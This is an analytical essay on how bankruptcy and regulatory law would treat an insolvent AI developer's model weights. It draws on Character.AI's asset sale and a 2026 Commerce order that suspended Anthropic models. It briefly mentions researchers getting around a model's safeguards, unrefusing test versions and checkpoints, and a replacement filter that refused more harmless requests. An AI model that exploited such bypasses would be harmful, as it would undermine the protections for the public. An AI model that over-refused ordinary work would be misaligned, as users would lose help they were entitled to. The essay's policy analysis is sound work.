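Section 363 allows a bankrupt company to sell assets, including its whole business, after notice and a court hearing. The company usually signs a contract with an opening bidder, called a "stalking horse", and then invites higher offers. The stalking horse normally gets a fee if it is outbid. The judge asks whether the company has a sound business reason to sell, whether the process was fair and whether the winning offer is the best available. The buyer usually takes the assets free of the company's old debts, and people with claims share the sale proceeds instead. An appeal can rarely undo a sale to an honest buyer once it has closed.

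The bankruptcy process mainly serves creditors. Secured lenders have first claim on the value of their collateral. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, then certain wages and taxes, then unsecured creditors. Shareholders get whatever remains, which is often nothing. A company may choose an offer that is "otherwise better" than the highest one, so a careful buyer could in theory win with a lower bid. In practice, "better" tends to mean that the buyer is more likely to pay or will take on more of the company's debts.

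The Bankruptcy Code gives people outside the company an official advocate in a few situations. When a hospital or other health care business goes bankrupt, section 333 normally requires an ombudsman to monitor patient care. Section 332 provides for a consumer privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data that its privacy policy promised not to pass on. The Code has no such official for dangerous technology, so an AI developer's bankruptcy could bring in an ombudsman to protect its customers' personal data but no one to consider who should hold its strongest model.

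### Disney's licence

On October 13, the day after it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI named Disney as its opening bidder. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology, along with certain legal claims. The licence covers training and safety code but not finished models or user data, according to Faisal (2026), *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. The two companies had been working together since at least September 18, when they signed a transition services agreement.

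Disney would receive $700,000 if it lost the bidding for Character.ai, and a rival had to bid at least $21.7 million, the sum of Disney's $20 million price, the $700,000 fee and another $1 million. Thirty-two states objected that this minimum would shut out bids that would leave the estate with more money (Rijo, *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney*, 2026). Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states, and Disney kept both terms (Rijo, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*, 2026).

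Because Disney's licence is non-exclusive, Character.AI can sell the same code to somebody else. A bankrupt frontier developer could likewise sell its weights to several buyers. Suppose three bidders would each pay $5 billion for a copy of a model, but none would pay more than $12 billion to be its only owner. The managers' duty to creditors would favour selling three copies, even though that would mean trusting three companies to guard the model. Buyers of a trade secret usually pay for exclusivity, so a single sale may still be more likely.

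### A buyer for everything else

Character.AI then needed a buyer for the app, the models and the users' data. On November 14 it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed a day earlier. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash, agreed to take on some debts and listed 55 contracts it wanted to keep. It would receive $350,000 if someone outbid it.

In the signed contract, which followed two days later, Character.AI made promises about user consent, age checks and its dealings with state attorneys general, but these would expire when the sale closed (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale. The contract also required a court order that let users' chats move without fresh consent, protected the buyer from claims over past chats and imposed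 no duties the buyer had not accepted.

Such terms are not unusual in a bankruptcy sale, because the seller will soon have no money to honour its promises. They are also why a buyer might pay more for a troubled chatbot in bankruptcy than outside it. But they leave the court's order as almost the only way to impose conditions on how the buyer treats users or runs the models.

### The dispute over an ombudsman

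Governments tried to obtain those conditions mainly through privacy law. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia filed nine conditions on October 14 for any buyer of Character.AI. The company's standard sale contract, published three weeks later, included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

On October 27, the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, asked for a privacy ombudsman. According to Smalley, the Trustee called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had changed it on July 1, while looking for a buyer. A chatbot had also assured users that it would not share their conversations without permission. The 39 states and the District of Columbia backed the request two days later, as Rijo reported in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs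 a privacy ombudsman* (2026).

Section 363 does not require an ombudsman if a sale is consistent with the company's policy, and Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed it to transfer the data. At a hearing on October 30, Shannon did not order an appointment but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On November 18, the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman.

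Thomson may review more than chat logs. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quoted North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the review would also cover any sale of AI-related assets and platform operations. But an ombudsman can only advise, and Thomson had less than two weeks before the auction and less than three before the sale hearing.

### The states' objection to selling the models

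By November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it filed an objection to the Smirks and Pangs deal. The deal involved more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The chats included conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sex. The states complained that the buyer could resell the chats and would not have to honour requests to delete them, and that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not given the court.

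The states also asked Shannon to exclude certain sensitive data, and any models trained on it, from the sale (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). Deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it, and people can sometimes recover personal details from a model's answers. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains on users' conversations. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that these included conversations with children under 13 whose parents had not given permission.

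The request may be hard to carry out. Character.AI told Smirks and Pangs that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are reliable, the court could separate the models trained on children's chats from the rest. But if the company used everyone's chats to train all its main models, excluding them would leave the buyer with an app but no models to run it.

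### Orders to destroy models

The states cited two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had made companies destroy models. The first concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had used some of those pictures to develop face-recognition software for businesses. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had built with those pictures.

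The second concerned WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without proper parental permission. Under a 2022 court order, they had to destroy the data and any models or algorithms built with information from children under 13. Jones likened both cases to Character.AI's. Kentucky's allegations look more like the WW case, which also involved children under 13 and a lack of parental permission.

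Both companies were still in business and had agreed to settle, so neither case shows what a bankruptcy judge can do over creditors' objections. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is more relevant because the company was in Chapter 11 at the time. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system had led staff to wrongly accuse customers. The settlement required the chain to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms it had developed from them, and the bankruptcy court had to approve it before it could take effect. An agency can therefore get models destroyed during a bankruptcy, at least when the company agrees and the models are a small part of what it owns.

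Destroying Character.AI's models would take away much of what it has to sell. In the Everalbum case, the company that had misused the data bore the loss, but here creditors would bear most of the loss. A judge might hesitate to impose that loss without proof that the training was illegal. Jones argued that Shannon should pause the sale until someone had examined the company's records. The company was losing over $8 million a month, so even a two-month pause would cost more than $16 million, about two thirds of the cash the platform eventually attracted.

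Shannon could also refuse to let the company sell some of the models. They would then stay with the estate, and somebody would still have to delete them or pay to guard them.

These orders would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous frontier model. The FTC required destruction because of how the companies had obtained the data, regardless of what the models could do. The same reasoning would apply to a harmless chatbot trained on children's messages, but not to a model trained on properly licensed text that could break into a power company's computers. Verification would also be difficult. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, which may be enough for a photo app, but a government would probably want stronger evidence that no copy of a frontier model remained.

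### The result of the auction

At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs raised its cash offer from $10 million to $24.7 million. The company valued the bid at over $32 million, including other forms of payment. Immersive Holdings offered $22.5 million in cash plus other payment, and can buy the platform if the winner does not complete the purchase. Disney won its licence for the original $20 million.

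The sale covers the brand, the app, the AI models and, by then, 58 contracts. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the associated data. That meets one of the states' main demands. The announcement includes no similar exception for models trained on those users' chats.

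Neither sale is final. Shannon is due to consider them on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31. The process has worked well as an auction so far, since the cash price for the platform more than doubled in 17 days. Users would also keep the accounts and characters they would have lost if the company had shut down.

### Did anyone check whether the buyer could look after the models?

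Published accounts of the filings do not mention anyone examining whether Smirks and Pangs could keep the weights secure or supervise the models. When Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, the court's rules required Character.AI to disclose the price, its connections to the bidder, the contracts the bidder would take over and the fee the bidder would receive if it lost. A buyer must show that it can perform the contracts it takes over, but that test protects the landlords and suppliers who are parties to them.

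At first the court did not know who the buyer was. Character.AI had tried to keep the backer's name secret, and the contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. In late November, Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that it identify its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, as Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). An investment firm can hire people to run an app safely, but disclosing the firm's name does not show that it has done so.

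Character.AI's models could go to one buyer while most of the people who know how to control them go to another. Disney has said that it will hire most of the company's workforce. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. Smirks and Pangs may persuade some of the others to stay, or pay Disney for help. Character.AI has said that the buyer will maintain its safety standards, but the contract as signed in November did not require this.

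These questions could still come up in Thomson's review or at the December hearing. Shannon could refuse to approve the sale unless the buyer accepted safety conditions, and Smirks and Pangs could then probably withdraw. The backup bid gives the judge some leverage, because it is only $2.2 million lower in cash.

### How different would a frontier developer be?

Character.AI trained its own models, but it was not a frontier AI developer. A thief who copied its weights would probably have obtained nothing more dangerous than models anyone can download, so the court had little reason to ask how the buyer would protect them. The case does not show that a judge would pay as little attention to the weights of Anthropic or OpenAI, or that the federal government would let an investment fund buy them without scrutiny.

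The case is also a poor guide to what would happen to dependent businesses. Most of Character.AI's users were individuals looking for company or entertainment. Losing a favourite character can be distressing, but it does not stop a hospital from working. The sale did not involve hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, or several suppliers who might themselves be in trouble.

The same law would apply, however, because Sections 363 and 365 do not distinguish between a model that writes romantic fiction and one that can find weaknesses in a bank's software. A judge could consider the difference, but only if someone raised it, and the managers and creditors would be under pressure to sell quickly.

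That pressure would be far greater at a frontier developer. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after its petition and expected to need about 80 days to complete the sale. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so at that pace it would need about $10 billion to last 80 days. It could save money by rejecting computing contracts, but if it rejected too many, it could no longer serve the customers who made the business worth buying.

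## Which safety duties survive bankruptcy, sale or loss of permission to operate?

A company that files for bankruptcy still has to obey public-safety law. US courts developed the rules for this mainly in cases about polluted land, and the same rules would apply to a frontier AI developer. But they preserve only duties that some other law already imposes, and hardly any law specifies how the holder of model weights must guard them or what it must do with them if it runs out of money. A solvent developer can face the same lack of legal duties if a government orders it to stop offering a model. Anthropic came close to this situation in June 2026, when it switched off its two newest models for everyone in response to a US order.

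### Enforcing safety law against a bankrupt company

The automatic stay stops creditors from collecting debts from a bankrupt company, but section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments using their police power, which is their general power to protect public health and safety. A regulator can start or continue a case against the company and enforce any order it wins, except an order to pay money. If a developer's model broke a state safety law, the state could get an order to switch it off during the bankruptcy. The state could also win a fine, but would have to seek payment alongside the other creditors. The exception does not cover a government whose main aim is to collect a debt.

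A separate statute, 28 U.S.C. 959(b), requires a trustee, a receiver or the managers who stay on in Chapter 11 to operate the company's property under the same state laws that apply to an ordinary owner. If state law requires a safety measure, creditors can't use the bankruptcy as an excuse to stop paying for it. Courts disagree about whether the statute also covers a trustee who has closed the business and is only selling what is left.

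### Abandoning dangerous property

Section 554 lets a trustee abandon property that burdens the estate or is worth very little to it. The property then usually goes back to the bankrupt company, which has no money to look after it. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986).

The case concerned Quanta Resources, which processed waste oil in New Jersey and New York and went bankrupt in 1981. Its Long Island City site held more than 70,000 gallons of oil contaminated with toxic chemicals called PCBs, stored in leaking containers. Nobody would buy the site, because the clean-up would cost more than the land was worth. The trustee abandoned it, dismissed the 24-hour guards, and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York then spent about $2.5 million on decontamination.

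The Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law that is reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. A footnote limits the rule to laws that address imminent and identifiable harm, and excludes speculative future violations. Many lower courts have since allowed trustees to abandon polluted land that posed no immediate danger.

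### Would model weights count as hazardous?

A court applying *Midlantic* to model weights would need to know which law the trustee would break by abandoning them. New York had detailed rules on toxic waste, but no state has rules on how to dispose of a model. A trustee would also call the danger speculative, because weights on a locked server, unlike leaking oil, do no harm until someone copies and runs them.

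The government's best reply may be that the Court did count harm that depended on an intruder. It observed that the trustee had made the Long Island City site more dangerous by removing guards and ending other measures that protected against public entry, vandalism and fire. The government would have a fairly strong case if the model could break into a power company's computers and thieves were known to want it, but a weak one for Character.AI's models. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

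Even a favourable ruling would have limited use, because *Midlantic* limits what a trustee can abandon, and trustees abandon things they can't sell. A frontier developer's best model would have buyers, and *Midlantic* does not stop a trustee from selling it to a careless buyer. The case would matter more for old models that no longer earn money but could still do harm, and for a model that a government had forbidden anyone to offer.

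### Who pays for the clean-up?

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton*, the 2019 Redwater case. Redwater was a small Alberta oil and gas company that owed its main lender about C$5 million. It held licences for 127 wells, pipelines and facilities, many of them exhausted, and Alberta law requires a licence holder to plug its old wells and restore the land. The receiver wanted to keep 17 of the most productive wells and their attached equipment, and disclaim the rest. The lender would have received the money from the good wells, leaving an industry fund to deal with the others.

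The court ruled against the receiver by five votes to two. It reasoned that the regulator was enforcing a duty to the public and stood to gain nothing financially, so it was not a creditor and was not bound by the order in which creditors are paid. Redwater's remaining value had to go towards the clean-up before the lender received anything.

US law favors lenders more than Canadian law does. Courts often treat clean-up during a bankruptcy as an expense of the case, which ranks ahead of ordinary creditors but usually behind a lender's claim on its collateral. Suppose a fund has lent a developer $3 billion against its model weights, and it would cost $60 million to guard the weights for a year, trace every copy and delete the ones nobody buys. Under the Canadian approach, the $60 million would be paid before the fund collected. In the US, the trustee could charge the fund for reasonable spending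 that protected its collateral, which might cover the guarding but probably not the deletion. A lender that expects safety costs to be paid first has a reason to check, before it lends, that the developer has set money aside for them.

The result in Redwater depended on Alberta's law, though. That law imposed a specific duty that the regulator could enforce, and it let the regulator refuse to transfer a licence to a buyer until someone had dealt with the old wells. A court could not give priority to a duty to secure or delete model weights unless a legislature had created that duty.

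### Can a regulator take away a bankrupt firm's licence?

If Congress did license frontier developers, government bodies could not, under section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code, revoke a licence solely because the holder was bankrupt or had failed to pay a debt that bankruptcy can cancel.

The leading case is *FCC v. NextWave* (2003). NextWave, a mobile phone company, had bid about $4.7 billion for 63 radio licences and was paying the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in instalments. After NextWave went bankrupt in 1998 and missed payments, the FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again for far more money. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for the cancellation, since prompt payment showed that a company was fit to use the airwaves. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one, holding that the FCC had cancelled the licences because NextWave did not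 pay and that its motive for insisting on payment made no difference.

A regulator could still revoke a bankrupt company's licence on safety grounds. An AI licence that ended when its holder filed for bankruptcy would conflict with section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code unless Congress wrote an exception. One that ended when the holder had too few staff left to monitor its models would probably be lawful. A staffing condition also suits the danger better, because a developer can lose its safety team months before it files.

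### Foreign buyers

Two bodies of law meant to keep technology from foreigners could affect who buys a frontier developer's weights at a bankruptcy auction. One is export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) explained, after a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not formally repealed it.

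That uncertainty ended on November 19, 2026, when BIS removed the entry for model weights from its control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A trustee could now probably send a frontier model to a buyer in Switzerland without a licence. Sanctions and bans on particular buyers and military uses would still apply. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence from that day on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chip technology to China. So the government could stop a foreign sale if officials heard about it in time.

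The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews purchases that could give foreigners control of a US business. It can impose conditions on a deal or refer it to the president, who can block it. A 2018 law confirmed that these reviews cover section 363 sales in bankruptcy, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2019). Most filings are voluntary, but parties must file if the business has technology that needs US export authorisation, according to another law firm, Buchanan. When BIS took model weights off the control list, it may therefore have removed a reason a foreign bidder for a developer would have to notify CFIUS.

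Some lawyers worry that foreign buyers use bankruptcy to get around these controls. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) cites Molycorp, whose bankruptcy let a Chinese mining company acquire rights to the only rare-earth mine in the United States. The speed of a bankruptcy sale makes review harder. iRobot, the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 with a plan to transfer ownership to its main Chinese supplier, Picea. On January 20 the government warned the court that a CFIUS review could affect the deal's timing, terms or completion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roomba Maker Bankruptcy Deal May Pose Security Risk, US Says* (2026). Three days later iRobot (2026) announced that Picea had acquired all its shares and that a new US subsidiary would oversee data protection.

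CFIUS can reopen a completed deal that it has not cleared, but this is a poor remedy when the buyer can copy what it bought. In 2020 Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter Systems, whose display equipment the US military uses, without telling CFIUS. President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter in July 2025. Suirui had not done so by February 2026, when the Justice Department sued, and on May 26, 2026 a judge put Jupiter under a receiver. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind. It took almost six years to remove Jupiter from Suirui's control. A buyer of an AI developer could have copied the model weights the day it bought the company and kept the copy after selling.

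The case shows that a US court will take a company away from its owner on security grounds and have someone else run it. But CFIUS has no authority over a purely American buyer, and export controls would affect such a buyer mainly through its foreign staff and customers. An American investment fund could buy a frontier model without showing CFIUS or the export control authorities that it knew how to keep the model secure.

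### AI laws on insolvency and transfer

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning bankruptcy. Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to keep its technical documents available to the authorities for ten years. Each member state must decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before then. The article doesn't require anyone to keep the system safe. It also doesn't cover the general-purpose models that frontier developers make, so it applies to a frontier developer only if the developer also supplies a high-risk system.

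The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must protect them against theft, and the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. However, the Act does not assign responsibility for the weights if the developer closes. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice promise to maintain their security measures until they have published a model's weights or securely deleted them. Signing is voluntary, and the promise offers little protection if no staff remain to delete the weights.

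California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, which must include how they secure the weights of unreleased models. The law has no clause on insolvency, closure or transfer. Section 959(b) should still oblige a bankrupt developer to follow its framework, at least while it is operating. But the state can collect at most $1 million per violation, so a developer that saved $4 million a month by ending its monitoring might decide to risk the fine.

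A sale leaves a larger gap because SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A fund that bought the weights and ran them unchanged would have trained nothing, so it might have no duties under the law. If it trained the model further, it would probably count as a frontier developer, but it would have to publish a framework only if it had $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

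New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, made anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model responsible for the duties that came with it. The state later rewrote the act to resemble California's law and seems to have dropped the transfer clause. Large developers will apparently have to tell a new state office who owns them and update the information when ownership changes, which would at least alert the state to a sale. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits from 2028. The Illinois law does not appear to address insolvency or transfer either. An auditor could notice that a developer was running short of safety staff, but would have no power to decide what happened to its models.

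### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic was financially healthy when it lost permission to offer its best models. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against such uses, and Mythos 5 had fewer.

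Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered people living in the United States without permanent residence and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately and had no end date.

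Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply, even though the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors and suppliers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts a claim by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws. In later tests, it found that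 weaker models, including a Chinese one with public weights, could find the same flaws. That suggests the order prevented little harm, although Anthropic had an interest in the result.

Service came back in stages. On June 26, a second letter let approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had concluded that suitable safeguards were in place. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and customers regained access on July 1, nineteen days after losing it. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the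 government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards.

### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick's letter relied on. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used it, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had previously used it to restrict every foreigner.

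Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as one. The customer receives only answers, and the weights stay on the developer's servers. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on many of another model's answers. It calls this argument unconvincing because BIS does not treat the mere possibility of obtaining a technology as a release of it.

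The courts never decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The same arguments would be much weaker if a developer were selling its weights. Both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay describe weights as the clearest case of controlled technology, since whoever receives them has the whole model. Commerce therefore has a stronger legal basis for stopping a bankrupt developer from selling its weights abroad than for stopping a solvent one from serving foreign customers.

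The letter had little precedent and little procedure behind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that it had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Four members of Congress from both parties had already sent a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what it would take to restore access and who would decide. A proper suspension procedure would settle these questions in advance.

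Developers now have reason to think they need government permission to release a model, even though no statute requires it. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argued that this amounted to licensing. If so, the system has no notice period, no right of appeal and no rule about what happens to a model when permission ends.

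### The Pentagon's longer notice

The government gave far more time in an earlier dispute with the same company. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company immediately, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude. Anthropic challenged the designation, and in September an appeals court upheld it 2–1.

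Some difference in notice is reasonable, because the Pentagon was choosing its own supplier while Commerce believed it was dealing with an urgent danger to the public. Still, the Pentagon gave itself six months because replacing a model in working systems takes time, and Fable 5's customers had the same problem with no notice. Commerce could also have written exceptions from the start. The letter of June 26 made an exception for organisations that run critical infrastructure, but they had already spent two weeks without the model.

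### Who keeps a model that nobody may use?

The June order restricted who could receive the weights, since giving them to any foreign national would have required a licence. Nothing published about the order indicates that Anthropic had to delete the weights, deposit them with anyone or let officials inspect how it stored them. Anthropic's two statements don't mention custody either. The company presumably kept the weights where they were. Customers could also use Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies may have had copies in their data centres.

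This did little harm because Anthropic had money, security staff and good reason to protect a model it expected to sell again. But the order may have made the weights harder to look after. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights could shut out foreign researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until the second letter, and that exemption covered only Mythos 5.

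An order of this kind also comes too late for any copy that has already left the developer's control. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) makes this point about models whose weights are public or otherwise known. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the service, but the same letter could not have recalled a stolen copy.

If the loss of revenue from a ban drove the developer into bankruptcy, the outcome could be much worse. A trustee might then hold weights that cost $2 million a month to guard and that no buyer could use. The police-power exception would keep the ban in force, and *Midlantic* might prevent the trustee from abandoning the weights, but neither would provide the money to guard them or determine who else should take them.

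## Who should hold the model weights and safety systems?

US law does not name a custodian for dangerous weights, so a trustee left with them would have to find somebody able to guard them. The right choice depends on the model. A court could sensibly give a university an old chatbot that is weaker than models anyone can download, but giving it a model that can break into a power company's computers would be reckless. A thief would also want several things besides the weights.

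### What needs guarding

The models a developer currently sells are the easiest to account for, because its engineers know which servers run them. Unreleased models are probably more dangerous, and developers may hold more of them in future. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Retired models need guarding too, since anyone who obtains the weights can run them.

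Developers also keep versions of a model that customers never see. Testers often use one trained to answer every request, to learn what the model could do for a criminal who had removed its refusals. A thief who stole that version would not need to remove them. Training also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals in case a machine crashes. A checkpoint from late in training may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it also lacks refusals if engineers saved it before they taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. One training run can leave hundreds of checkpoints in ordinary storage, which fewer people monitor.

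A developer may hold dangerous files besides its models. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it may pay experts to write difficult questions and correct answers, which would also help a weapon maker. It may also have a list of flaws that its models have found in other companies' software. Anthropic worked with partners to find and close such flaws using its Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. A custodian shouldn't simply lock the list away, because attackers may discover the same flaws on their own. Someone has to keep reminding the software's makers about the flaws until they are fixed.

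Monitoring logs record what customers asked and how the model answered. Investigators need them to trace misuse, but the logs may also contain medical details and trade secrets. A custodian might not receive all of them. For example, Anthropic now lets business customers keep the prompts and responses from its strongest models on their own servers, as Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). The filters that block dangerous requests are also sensitive, because an attacker with a copy can practise getting past them in private. A custodian should secure passwords and encryption keys before anything else on this list, because they give access to all the rest.

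### Who already has copies or rights?

A receiver who took over a developer's own servers would not control every copy. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. The research category included models meant only for internal use but otherwise excluded weights, model designs and the code for running and adjusting models, so Microsoft kept its longer rights to those (Microsoft, 2025).

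The companies changed the agreement in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Microsoft's announcement did not cover the research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft could now claim a model that OpenAI had never released. A bankrupt OpenAI could sell its released models to someone else, but the buyer would probably have to share them with Microsoft until 2032.

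Windows Central reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, once assured customers that they need not worry "if tomorrow OpenAI disappeared", because Microsoft had the rights, staff and computing power to carry on. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has since changed, but its rights would still help a hospital that depends on one of the models. They could also hinder a receiver trying to withdraw a dangerous model, because Microsoft would have a legal argument for continuing to run it.

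Anthropic has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. All four named companies also develop their own models. To run a model in a rented data centre, a developer has to put the weights there. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer cannot open, according to Amazon's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. If Anthropic's receiver wanted those copies deleted, it would have to ask Amazon and Google to delete them and trust that they had done so.

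Governments and customers may hold copies too. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs nuclear weapons, announced in August that it was running OpenAI's o3 model on a supercomputer connected to a classified network. A bankruptcy trustee without a security clearance probably couldn't inspect that copy. Microsoft plans to license the weights of its own MAI models to businesses, which could adapt the models but run them only in Microsoft's cloud (Dobler, *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, 2026). If other developers did the same, their customers might gain the rights that section 365(n) gives to licence holders, and a custodian would have to track hundreds of adapted models.

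### How a handover would work

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes advice from the US standards institute NIST that work on a system posing catastrophic risks should "cease in a safe manner". It also advises developers to assign people in advance to deactivate a model that misbehaves. But this guidance is for companies that are still operating. A handover of model weights and safety systems has to work when the managers may be leaving and the suppliers may be unpaid.

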